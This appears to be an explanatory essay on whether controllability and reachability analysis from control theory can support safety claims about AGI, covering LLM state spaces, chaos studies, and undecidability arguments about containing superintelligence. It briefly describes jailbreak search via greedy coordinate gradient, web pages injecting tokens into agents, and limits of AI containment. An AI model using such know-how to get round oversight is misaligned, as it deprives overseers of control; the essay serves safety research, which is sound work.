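# Can controllability and reachability analysis support safety claims about AGI, given how complex AI systems are?

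## What controllability and reachability mean, and where an AI system has states and inputs

Controllability and reachability are concepts from control theory, the engineering and mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Engineers can sometimes use them to prove which conditions a machine can and can never get into. Researchers disagree about whether such proofs could support safety claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, given how large and complex AI systems already are.

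*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) uses "control" in its strict mathematical sense, which means choosing inputs so that a system's output follows a desired path or ends at a desired value. An early example is the centrifugal governor on James Watt's steam engine. Metal balls spin with the engine. When it runs too fast, they swing outward and partly close the valve that admits steam to the cylinder, which slows the engine.

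To analyse such a device, an engineer writes down four things. The *state* is the information about the system that, together with its future inputs, determines what it does next, or the probabilities of what it does next. For the steam engine, the state includes speed and boiler pressure. The *input* is whatever someone outside the system can set. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes, given the present state and input. The *output* is what an observer measures, which often contains much less information than the state. In symbols, x′ = f(x, u) and y = h(x), where x is the state, x′ its rate of change, u the input and y the output. For a system that moves in discrete steps, f gives the next state directly.

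The *reachable set* contains all the states, or all the outputs, that a system can arrive at from given starting states under the allowed inputs. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies these definitions to language models and uses R(x₀) for the set reachable from a starting state x₀. A system has *controllability* if R(x₀) is the entire state space for every x₀, meaning that suitable inputs can drive it from any state to any other. It has *output controllability* if suitable inputs can produce any output from any starting state. Neither property implies the other. If one heater warms both ends of a room equally, a person can set the average temperature but not the difference between the ends, so the average is controllable as an output but the full state is not. Conversely, an operator may be able to drive a machine into any state while its output, a gauge,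 is stuck at zero.

Reachability can concern a single starting point, while controllability concerns all of them. The difference matters in conversation with a chatbot. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *GenCtrl* that people who try to steer generative models tend to assume both that some input will produce the desired answer from the present prompt and that the same would hold from any other prompt. The paper also defines controllability on a chosen subset of outputs, a restriction that is useful for safety.

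### Kalman's rank test

A linear system has dynamics of the form x′ = Ax + Bu, where the matrices A and B are here taken to be constant. Rudolf Kalman published an exact test of controllability for these systems in 1963.

A cart on a frictionless track has a state with two parts, position x₁ and velocity x₂, and its input u is a push. Position changes at the rate of the velocity and velocity at the rate of the push, so x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u. The matrix A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), B is the column (0, 1), and their product AB is the column (1, 0). Placing B and AB side by side gives the matrix [B, AB], whose rank, the number of independent columns, is 2. That equals the number of state variables, so the system is controllable, meaning that the right sequence of pushes brings the cart to any position at any velocity.

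If the input enters the other equation instead, so that x₁′ = x₂ + u and x₂′ = 0, it can shift the cart's position but can't change its velocity, x₂. B becomes (1, 0), AB becomes (0, 0), and the rank falls to 1. A cart that starts with velocity 3 keeps that velocity whatever the input, so its reachable set is the line x₂ = 3.

The example shows why the test works. B is the direction in which an input immediately pushes the state. AB is the direction of that push after the dynamics have acted on it, and so on up to A^(N−1)B for a system with N state variables. Liu and Barabási derive the general result that every state the system can reach from zero is a combination of these columns, and that higher powers of A add no new direction. If the rank is less than N, a system that starts at zero stays in a smaller subspace, whatever the size or duration of the input.

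Passing the test shows that a system can reach a state, but not that it can stay there. The cart can pass through position 5 at velocity 3, but it cannot remain in that state. The test also puts no limit on the size of the inputs. Liu and Barabási report that steering a network of N nodes through just one of them can take energy that grows exponentially with N, so a system may be controllable in theory but require more energy than any real actuator can supply.

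Nonlinear systems, including neural networks, have no general test as powerful as Kalman's. Engineers instead use local tests, in which they replace the dynamics near a resting point with the best linear approximation and apply Kalman's test to that. If the approximation passes, the real system is controllable near that point, but a failure is inconclusive. Liu and Barabási show this with a car whose state consists of two position coordinates, the heading and the angle of the front wheels, and whose inputs are driving speed and steering speed. The linear approximation fails the test because neither the sideways position nor the heading responds to any input. The full nonlinear model is still controllable, because the car can move sideways by going back and forth with the wheels turned, as in parallel parking.

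A safety analyst who took the failed linear test as proof that the car cannot move sideways would make a dangerous error, ruling out a state that the car can reach in a few manoeuvres. Some weaker properties are easier to check, such as local accessibility (roughly, whether the reachable set near the start has any volume), but deciding full controllability is NP-hard for some nonlinear systems, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

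### Proving safety with reachable sets

A system can be proved safe without being controllable. The proof starts from a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as safe, given here as a set of unsafe states. The analyst then works out which states the system can reach under every allowed input. If none of them are unsafe, the system is safe. Suppose the cart becomes unsafe at velocity 10. With the input in the second arrangement, the cart stays on the line x₂ = 3, which never meets the unsafe region. The cart fails the controllability test because the input cannot change its velocity, and this also proves that it is safe.

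*Reachability analysis* means computing or bounding reachable sets. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes two directions. Forward analysis starts from the initial states and checks whether the system could reach an unsafe state. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and finds the states from which the system could reach them. Forward analysis suits checking a whole system from a worst-case start, while an operator can use backward analysis to see which present states are still safe.

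Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed. Dreyfus, Héam and Kouchnarenko (2013) note in *Enhancing Approximations for Regular Reachability Analysis* that reachability is undecidable in most formalisms, meaning that no single algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. Analysts therefore usually compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that is certain to contain the true reachable set. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the true reachable set contains none either.

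A small example shows how this can prove safety and how it can fail. Suppose a number starts between 0 and 1. At each step it is halved and then an input between −1 and 1 is added, and values of 3 or more are unsafe. The highest possible value is 1 at the start, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Since half of 2 plus 1 is again 2, a number between −2 and 2 can never leave that range, which engineers call an invariant set. This proves that the system is safe at every future step. Now suppose the calculation is inexact, and the analyst adds a margin of 0.25 at each step to be sure of covering every possible value. The upper bound then approaches 2.5, which still proves safety. With a margin of 0.6, the bound passes 3 at the fourth step, so the analysis fails to prove safety even though the system itself has not changed.

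Real tools have the same problem on a larger scale. *POLAR-Express* (2023) describes the usual method for machines in which a neural network chooses the inputs, which is to compute a superset of the states reachable within one short time step, use that superset as the starting set for the next step, and repeat. Each step therefore carries forward the overestimation from earlier steps. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) calls the way these errors amplify one another the "wrapping effect". *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) warns that unrealistic modelling assumptions can also enlarge the reachable set until the analysis becomes too pessimistic to use.

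Logicians call a method *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Over-approximation is sound but not complete, because the result is inconclusive when the enlarged set touches the unsafe region. Every test run visits states that the system really can reach, so one bad run proves the system unsafe. But the next run could still fail after a million clean ones, so treating clean runs as proof of safety would be unsound.

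A proof is sound only for the dynamics and inputs that the analyst wrote down. In the example, an input of 2.5 takes the number from 1 to 3 in a single step. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that inputs stay between −1 and 1, and this input does not. When the system acts on its surroundings, the assumptions include a *world model*, a mathematical description of the environment, and the guarantee holds only relative to that description.

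### Steering a system and keeping others from steering it

An operator wants to be able to steer the system, which requires controllability, meaning that for every target state, some input leads there. A safety guarantee requires that no input, from the operator or anyone else, leads to an unsafe state.

Full controllability is therefore the wrong goal. If a system is controllable in the textbook sense and has even one unsafe state, an attacker who can supply the same inputs as the operator can bring about that state. A careful operator should want the system to be controllable only within the safe states, as in the subset definition that Cheng and colleagues use, and unable to reach any others. It also helps to give different people separate inputs, as when passengers have no access to the cockpit. For an AI system, this might mean that only the developer can change the weights or cut the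 power.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define control and safety separately. Control means that one system can influence another to bring about the states the first one desires. They call this insufficient for safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves. They treat safety as a worst-case guarantee, which researchers model as a game against an ideal adversary. Operators and attackers can still use the same software. Bhargava and colleagues find prompts that steer a language model to a chosen word using an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues had developed to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce the objectionable content it was trained to refuse. A high success rate means that the model is easier to steer but also less secure.

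In ordinary speech, a controllable AI system is one that does what people tell it and, above all, stops when they tell it to. This differs from controllability in the technical sense. A system obeys a stop command if, from every state, one particular input that the operator knows in advance leads to the halted states. Controllability covers every target state, but it requires only that a suitable input exist, not that anyone know what it is. A model might halt on a string of forty or so characters that no one has ever found, yet carry on when its user types "stop". A lathe with a good emergency switch stops on command, which is what matters to the person standing next to it, even if its control panel can put it into very few of its conceivable states.

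Ordinary speech is also vague about what counts as obedience. Brcic and Yampolskiy list four possibilities, taken from earlier work by Yampolskiy. If a user tells an agent to delete old files, an agent under *explicit* control takes the words literally and deletes everything old, including tax records. Under *implicit* control, it applies common sense and keeps the tax records. Under *aligned* control, it works out that the user is short of disk space and frees up space instead. Under *delegated* control, it decides for itself what arrangement would be best for the user in the long run. Kalman's mathematics does not help choose among these. From here on, "controllability" has its technical sense.

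### Where an AI system has its states and inputs

Analysing an AI system's controllability or reachability requires first defining its state. There are at least three reasonable definitions, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

The lowest level is the *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper in favour of formal control theory in AI alignment, treats the weights as the state and the training updates as the input. The dynamics are w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t), where w is the list of weights, u is the update and ξ is random noise from training on small batches of data. The output is a measure of behaviour, such as a toxicity score.

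Without noise, this system trivially passes Kalman's test, because anyone who can apply any update can reach any weights in one step by subtracting the difference between the current and target weights. This has almost no practical use, because developers can choose only the data and training settings that determine the updates, and nobody knows which weights produce the behaviour they want. Perrier's toy model avoids the problem of unknown target weights by assuming that the score is a known linear function of the weights plus noise, which he presents as the simplest possible stand-in. For a real network, working out how weights relate to behaviour is the main difficulty. His larger proposal places training in a stack of ten layers, from hardware up to multi-agent systems and society, each with its own state variables, measurements and means of intervention.

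Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the state is the text. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, its *context*, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Bhargava and colleagues take the token sequence as the state. At each step, either the user adds a token, which is the input, or the model adds one by sampling from its probabilities. The output is the last few tokens. Unlike the state of a steam engine, this state grows with each step. The user could trivially reach any output by typing it in, so the definition of reachability has to exclude that case. Cheng and colleagues treat each turn of dialogue as one step and use an output such as the length or formality of the reply. Since each reply depends on everything earlier in the exchange, the full state is the whole transcript.

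The model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a context, normally follow from the weights and the tokens, so they add no information to the state. But an engineer can also add to the activations directly, a technique called activation steering, which gives the system a second input that ordinary users don't have.

The number of contexts is finite, because a model has a vocabulary of T tokens and accepts at most K tokens at once. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that such a model is equivalent to a Markov chain, a system that moves among finitely many states with fixed probabilities, and that the chain has on the order of T^K states. A vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens give 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, contexts. No computer will ever list them all, since the observable universe has only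 roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and each further token of context multiplies the number of contexts by 50,000. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, Zekri and colleagues estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions from a context to a next token, while the training data contained 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

Enumeration works when the vocabulary and context are tiny. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of up to three tokens. That allows 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 contexts, and they wrote out the full 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities, which shows what can follow each context.

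*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that the count of 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts is too high for ordinary language, because only a small number b of words can sensibly follow a given word. This cuts the number of contexts to roughly T × b^(K−1). If b were 100, about 10²⁰⁰³ contexts would remain, which is still far too many to list. A proof of safety against attackers can't rely on this smaller count, because attackers can type nonsense. Bhargava and colleagues deliberately include meaningless strings among the states and inputs.

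But a large state space does not by itself make a system impossible to analyze. The cart on its track has infinitely many states, and Kalman's test covers all of them in one small calculation because the cart's dynamics have a simple structure that the test relies on. No one has found such a structure in a language model's dynamics, and that is a more serious obstacle than the number of states.

Randomness is another difficulty at this level. A model that samples from its full range of probabilities gives every token some chance, so strictly speaking every text, including unsafe text, is reachable from every context. To get an informative reachable set, researchers have to restrict which outputs count as reachable. Bhargava and colleagues have the model always choose its most likely token, which makes it deterministic, and Cheng and colleagues disregard outcomes below a chosen probability.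 Both restrictions are sensible, but a deployed model may operate under neither.

The third level is an *agent*, a language model inside a program that carries out the actions its output calls for, such as running code or sending an e-mail, and puts the results back into the context. The state now includes files, databases, accounts and anything else those actions can change. Bhargava and colleagues say their definition extends to models with tools, and formally it does, but the transition rule must then describe everything a tool call can set off. The inputs also change, because when an agent fetches a web page, whoever wrote that page supplies tokens to it, just as the user does.

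Many of the harms that people worry about belong to this level, since an emptied bank account is a state of the bank's database, not of anybody's context window. Brcic and Yampolskiy define the state as the condition of the entire universe. That definition leaves nothing out, but nobody can write down the dynamics. Any usable analysis must use an *abstraction*, a simpler model of the system that keeps only the distinctions relevant to the safety question. For a payments agent, these might be the balance and whether a person has approved the transfer.

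A claim such as "this system cannot disclose a customer's address" therefore means little until someone specifies which state and which inputs it covers. There may be no prompt that gets the address out of the current model, but a few training updates could add it to the weights. An agent with access to the customer database can look the address up even if the weights don't contain it.

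## The view that AI systems are complex adaptive systems beyond formal analysis

The proofs described so far all start from an explicit mathematical description of the system's dynamics. One group of researchers doubts that this approach will achieve much with advanced AI. They compare AI systems with insect colonies, cities and financial markets, whose overall behaviour keeps surprising even people who study them and know their parts well.

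### What makes a system complex and adaptive

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) takes its definition of a complex system from Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. Simon calls a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a non-simple way. He writes that working out how the whole will behave is "not a trivial matter", even for someone who understands every part and how it acts on the others, but it may still be possible. A *complex adaptive system* has parts that also change their behaviour in response to one another. For example, drivers who hear of a traffic jam turn into the side streets and jam those instead.

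Lists of the features of complex adaptive systems vary, but five matter here: many interacting parts, feedback, emergence, adaptation and an open environment. A frozen language model, whose weights no longer change, has fewer of these features than an agent with memory and tools, and a population of agents has the most.

A frozen model, an agent and a population of agents all have many interacting parts. In a frozen model, these parts are the tokens. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes tokens as particles and *attention*, the operation that lets a model combine information from different tokens, as the force between them. In an agent, the interacting parts also include files and programs, and in a population they include other agents as well.

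All three have feedback too. A frozen model feeds each token it writes back into its context, so a model that has repeated a phrase a few times can get stuck repeating it. An agent also gets feedback through its environment, for example when it edits a file and reads the edited version a day later. In a population, feedback can pass through people and markets. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices, influence what buyers pay, and then use those prices for their next predictions.

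Emergence means that the whole has properties its parts lack. According to Kolt and colleagues, training error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power, but particular abilities appear without warning. GPT-3's greater size gave it the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for years. In both cases, the ability appeared in a new model. A frozen model gains no new abilities while it runs, though its users may discover some that nobody tested for. In a population of agents, new behavior can emerge during operation, for instance if two trading agents drive a price up in a way that neither would alone.

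A frozen model's weights do not change, but Farid points out that *in-context learning* makes the distinction between fixed and adaptive systems less clear. Given worked examples in a prompt, one layer of a simplified version of the transformer, the usual design of language models, can carry out a step of gradient descent, the calculation used in training. This is less of a problem for a reachability proof than it sounds, because the examples are part of the context, which is the state, and the rule that turns a context into the next token stays the same. An agent with memory carries what it learns in context from one task to the next. If developers retrain a population of agents on the agents' own records, the rule itself changes.

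A frozen model receives input from its environment only through the tokens in its context, while an agent that browses the web can take in anything people have put there. Agents in a population are also part of one another's environment. Designers have some choice about how much a system interacts with its environment, and Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems with few outside connections to pose less severe risks.

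The term "complex adaptive system" describes a population of agents well, a single agent with memory and tools fairly well, and a frozen model only in part.

### What holders of the view conclude

Kolt and colleagues argue that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm will follow. Failures can also spread, as when a power cut takes down internet connections and their loss causes more power cuts. Because many products run on the same few models, a small defect in one model can appear at once in every product that uses it. By the time anyone understands the danger, it may be too late to intervene. On this view, AI safety is continuing work, with strategies that have to change along with the systems.

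Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early on incomplete evidence and revise their rules as more comes in. They compare this with a pandemic lockdown, which works best before anyone has full information. The harm from waiting multiplies as the danger spreads, while the burden of early precautions often grows only additively.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls for research on the dynamics of AI systems and the institutions around them, using causal models and simulations of many interacting agents. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) treats the problem as one already familiar from other complex systems and recommends testing interventions in simulation. Both proposals still need a model of the dynamics. A simulation follows some of the paths the model allows, whereas reachability analysis has to cover all of them.

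Yampolskiy (2020) reaches the bleakest conclusion in *On Controllability of AI*, that people can at best build *safer* AI, never entirely safe AI, and that this is not good enough when the risk is human extinction. But he deliberately analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He leaves the easier and average cases for future work, and a first AGI might well be one of them.

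None of these works proves that reachability analysis must fail for AGI. Kolt and colleagues note that a precautionary rule, which requires developers to show that a risky system is safe before using it, may require robust technical safety guarantees. If Kolt and colleagues are right about the danger, such guarantees become more valuable, however hard they are to obtain. Perrier names infeasibility as the main criticism of his own proposal and answers it with probabilistic methods.

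### Four claims with different consequences

The argument conflates four claims that would affect a reachability proof in different ways: the state space is too large, the dynamics are too sensitive, nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from its parts, and the system changes after the analysis.

Yampolskiy quotes Werkhoven and colleagues, who argue that nobody can tell a machine what to do in a complex and unpredictable environment, because the space of states and actions would explode. They are writing about instructions, but the same explosion stops an analyst from checking states one at a time. As in the example of the cart on its track, this need not matter when the dynamics have a simple structure. Without such a structure, the over-approximation tends to grow until the analysis is inconclusive, which leaves the analyst without a proof.

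Sensitivity means that a tiny difference in the starting state soon becomes a large one. This rules out long forecasts of a particular path. It also makes step-by-step calculations harder, because the dynamics enlarge the margin of error added at each step. But a path that nobody can forecast may still stay within a small region.

Proofs that check each part separately would fail if the behaviour of the whole did not follow from the parts. Suppose two purchasing agents share an account holding $1,000, and each can spend at most $600. Either agent acting alone leaves at least $400, but together they can overdraw the account by $200. An analyst who checks each agent separately will miss this. Emergent behaviour of this kind can be found by analysing the combined system, here with the shared balance as the state.

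Sometimes the whole system even follows a simpler law than its parts. Farid found that a model's escape from a repetition loop depends on the *temperature*, which sets how randomly it samples, and on the gap between its scores for the repeated token and the highest-scoring alternative. The alternative's probability is e^(−gap/temperature) times that of the repeated token. With a gap of 5, that factor is about 1/150 at temperature 1 and 1/22,000 at temperature 0.5. Farid tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia, both small by current standards, without having to trace what each weight contributes. The law covers a narrow behaviour, and nobody has found a similar one for deception or theft.

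If a system changes after the analysis, the proof applies only to the old version. The analyst can repeat the proof after every change, or include the changing part in the state and limit how it may change. This problem seems the most dangerous of the four in practice, because an update can go unnoticed and leave people relying on a proof that no longer applies. When a system is too large or too sensitive to analyze, the analyst at least knows that there is no proof.

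### How sensitive AI systems are

Researchers have measured sensitivity at several levels, starting with training. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a tiny network with 272 weights in two layers. He varied each layer's learning rate, which sets how far a training step moves the weights, and recorded whether training converged or diverged. Each image of the results had 4,096 by 4,096 points, one for each of nearly 17 million training runs. He then zoomed in on the boundary between the two outcomes, doubling the magnification about 50 times. New detail kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude, which makes the boundary a *fractal*.

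He found the same in all six of his set-ups, including one with a single training example. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up, reports fractal-like boundaries in transformers as well, and gives the fractal dimensions of his boundaries as 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2, so the most tangled of his boundaries almost fill the area they run through.

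This makes proofs about settings near the boundary difficult, because any margin of error around such a setting is likely to contain both successful and failed runs, which an over-approximation can't separate. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings typically lie near the edge of instability. He also says that he chose by hand which regions to explore and that some parts of the boundary are not fractal. For example, when only the output layer is trained, the problem reduces to linear regression, whose dynamics are known exactly.

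The experiment is weaker evidence about AGI than its pictures suggest. It tests whether training diverges, not what a trained model does. The effect also doesn't require a complex system. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produces fractal boundaries by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss function (a measure of the error that training tries to reduce), even with only one adjustable variable.

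A study of text generation provides more relevant evidence. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) ran a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, always selecting the most likely next token. They shifted the numbers representing the prompt by a total distance of less than a thousandth and compared the runs. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical text, while the difference between their activations persisted and sometimes shrank. Once a single token differed, it became part of the context and the runs quickly diverged.

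The usual measure of chaos is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate λ at which a small difference grows in proportion to e^(λt). Jaca and colleagues could not get a reliable value because the differences grew in jumps. However, they could prevent the divergence by letting the model attend only to a moderate number of recent tokens. The altered prompt then fell outside that range before it had changed anything, so the runs never diverged. They compared whole runs in this way on only one model.

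Rounding errors can change which token a language model chooses. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B with changes near the limit of the computer's numerical precision. Most had no effect, but a few caused sudden jumps. They also deliberately shifted the representation of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens almost tied, then applied a grid of further changes of at most a hundred-millionth in each of two directions. The winning token differed between neighbouring grid points about 16% of the time. The choice is much steadier when one token is clearly ahead.

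Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five agents that debated a policy question for 20 rounds and then recommended one of three options. They removed all randomness on their own hardware, so exact reruns were identical. For each of 12 scenarios, they prepared 20 versions of the text that differed in wording or layout but not in meaning. The debates diverged between versions in nearly every scenario, and the final recommendation often changed. When the agents judged independently, their decisions were often less sensitive to these changes.

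The researchers also repeated identical runs on commercial services at temperature 0, a setting that many users expect to give the same answer every time. In one scenario, the distance between runs grew by about 2% a round when all the agents used the same model and had no assigned roles. With different models and no roles, it grew by about 10% a round, or fivefold over the 17 rounds measured. Some of this divergence comes from the services' own randomness, so the tests without randomness are better evidence of sensitivity. Shortening the agents' memory of earlier arguments from 15 to 3 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it.

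Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense, or that all committees are unstable. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), which traces how changed tokens affect a similar committee, does not claim that every such change alters the decision. Interaction can also make agents more stable. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), messages between paired agents removed the instability of two models at temperature 0, but made two others unstable when the prompt had a "social" framing.

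These results weaken the case for testing more than the case for proof. If a harmless rewording can reverse a committee's recommendation, a good result on one wording is weak evidence about the result on another. A reachability proof, if someone can find one, covers every allowed wording at once.

### A chaotic system inside a provable boundary

The Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection and the standard example of chaos, shows how such a proof can work. With the usual constants, its dynamics are x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = x(28 − z) − y and z′ = xy − (8/3)z. Its Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so a difference of one millionth between two starting states grows to about 1 in about 15 time units, and any forecast of the exact state soon becomes useless.

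Now let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Its rate of change is V′ = 2xx′ + 2yy′ + 2(z − 38)z′. After substituting the dynamics, the terms in xyz and xy cancel, which leaves

V′ = 2[962.7 − 10x² − y² − (8/3)(z − 19)²].

The bracket is positive only inside an egg-shaped region around (0, 0, 19), and every point of that region is within about 39.3 of (0, 0, 38). V′ is therefore negative everywhere on a sphere of radius 40 around (0, 0, 38). Every path that touches the sphere is heading inwards, so a path that starts inside can never leave. Engineers call the sphere and its interior a *trapping region*. It is an invariant set, like the range from −2 to 2 in the earlier example.

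If the system is unsafe when x reaches 50, this proves it safe for all time from every starting point inside the sphere. The proof doesn't follow individual paths, so the chaos does not affect it. If the system is unsafe when x reaches 30, the sphere is too large to prove safety, even though x stays within about 20 of zero once the system has settled into its usual motion. The analyst would need a smaller region. If the system is unsafe when x reaches 15, no proof is possible, because x does reach 15.

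Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, proves that a feedback loop built from a language model stays within a bounded region, even at settings where it appears chaotic. Normally a program picks one token and feeds it back. Jones instead feeds back the average of all the tokens' numerical representations, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. He mapped a range of settings for a model with half a billion parameters, and in part of that range about 30% of the settings were chaotic by his test. The loop stays bounded because an average of token representations always lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains them all, so every path enters that shape after one step and stays there.

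Jones also used interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed upper and lower bounds through a calculation, to prove that the loop has certain stable repeating orbits. These proofs cover the full transformer, so having half a billion parameters does not by itself put a system beyond rigorous analysis. But the loop differs from ordinary text generation, where the context grows, and the orbits are only a small part of its behavior. The shape that traps the paths is a valid bound, but it contains the representation of every token, including those in any harmful sentence, so it excludes nothing a safety analyst would want to exclude.

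The committees have the same problem. Shimao and colleagues record the agents' average preference as three shares that add up to 1, so however chaotic the debate, it always stays within a triangle whose corners are the three options. But all three recommendations lie inside that triangle. If one of them is unsafe, the analyst has to find a smaller region that excludes it and that the debate cannot leave under any allowed wording. Such a region may not exist if the wordings that lead to safe and unsafe options are as finely mixed as Sohl-Dickstein's learning rates.

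## The view that logic and computational complexity rule the guarantees out

Researchers who compare AI systems with markets and insect colonies think proofs about AI systems are very hard to obtain. Others make the stronger claim that theorems of logic and computer science rule out guarantees about a sufficiently general system, whatever engineers learn about it. Their argument begins with Alan Turing's work on questions that no computer program can settle.

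### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. This problem, called the *halting problem*, is a reachability question. The program's state is the content of its memory and its place in the code, the dynamics are the rules by which the machine executes each instruction, and the program halts if it ever reaches the halted state.

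In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given property, if that property depends only on the program's outputs for each input and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem applies to "never prints a customer's address" but not to "is less than 100 lines long", which concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting the lines.

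Anyone who had a checker for such a property could use it to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker correctly tells, for every program, whether that program ever prints a customer's address. Take any program P and input w, and write a new program that runs P on w, discards whatever P prints, and then prints the address. The new program prints the address if and only if P halts on w, so the checker's verdict on it reveals whether P halts on w. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every P and w, so the checker cannot exist.

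In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose P tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first even number that is not such a sum. Then "run P, then print the address" prints the address only if the conjecture is false, so a checker that could always classify such programs could settle the conjecture.

The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A checker can still be right about millions of programs and answer "don't know" for the rest. A person can also prove a particular program safe, especially if its programmer wrote it with the proof in mind.

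### From arbitrary programs to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to AI far more capable than the best human minds. They split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether a program R harms people when given D, a description of the state of the world. Control(R, D) runs the program only if Harm classifies it as harmless. They then build a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) and then carries out a harmful act. The program reaches the harmful act only if the machine halts, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem, as in the proof of Rice's theorem.

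So far the result concerns arbitrary programs, whereas a superintelligence would be one particular program. To apply the result to it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine's program can simulate every other program and that its inputs may include any of them. Under this assumption, a question about a single fixed program can be undecidable. For example, an interpreter runs whatever code it receives, and no algorithm can correctly sort all its possible inputs into harmful and harmless, so no filter could admit exactly the harmless ones. A filter could still block every harmful input if it also blocked some harmless ones, but the proof does not establish how many it would have to block.

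*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), disputes both the inference and the assumption. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can simulate any program, but few people would conclude from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

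The reply is right about the logic, but its design advice is hard to follow for an agent whose job is to write and run new code, because such an agent executes programs that nobody has examined. The computer it runs on can still limit what those programs do. If that computer has no network connection, an analyst can prove that the code sends no e-mail without examining it, since no program on that computer can send any. Alfonseca and colleagues also object that isolation would deprive people of most of the benefits of a superintelligence. They argue that work on epidemics, poverty and climate change needs machines with general programming languages, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input, and that such machines fall outside the restricted classes of program that formal verification handles. This claim about what the work needs is an engineering judgement that does not follow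 from the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the *busy beaver*, the machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, among all Turing machines with a given number of states. No algorithm can find the busy beaver for every number of states. In 2021 they reported that mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with fewer than five. The best known five-state machine halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that no such machine halts after more steps. The proof uses general methods for most machines and separate proofs for the rest. The general problem remains undecidable, so the effort must grow without limit as the number of states grows, as Alfonseca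 and colleagues explain, but undecidability does not make the problem unsolvable for any particular number of states.

They conclude that, in practice, people would have to accept a small but nonzero error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful. Even this conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because a checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid errors by giving a verdict only when it has a proof.

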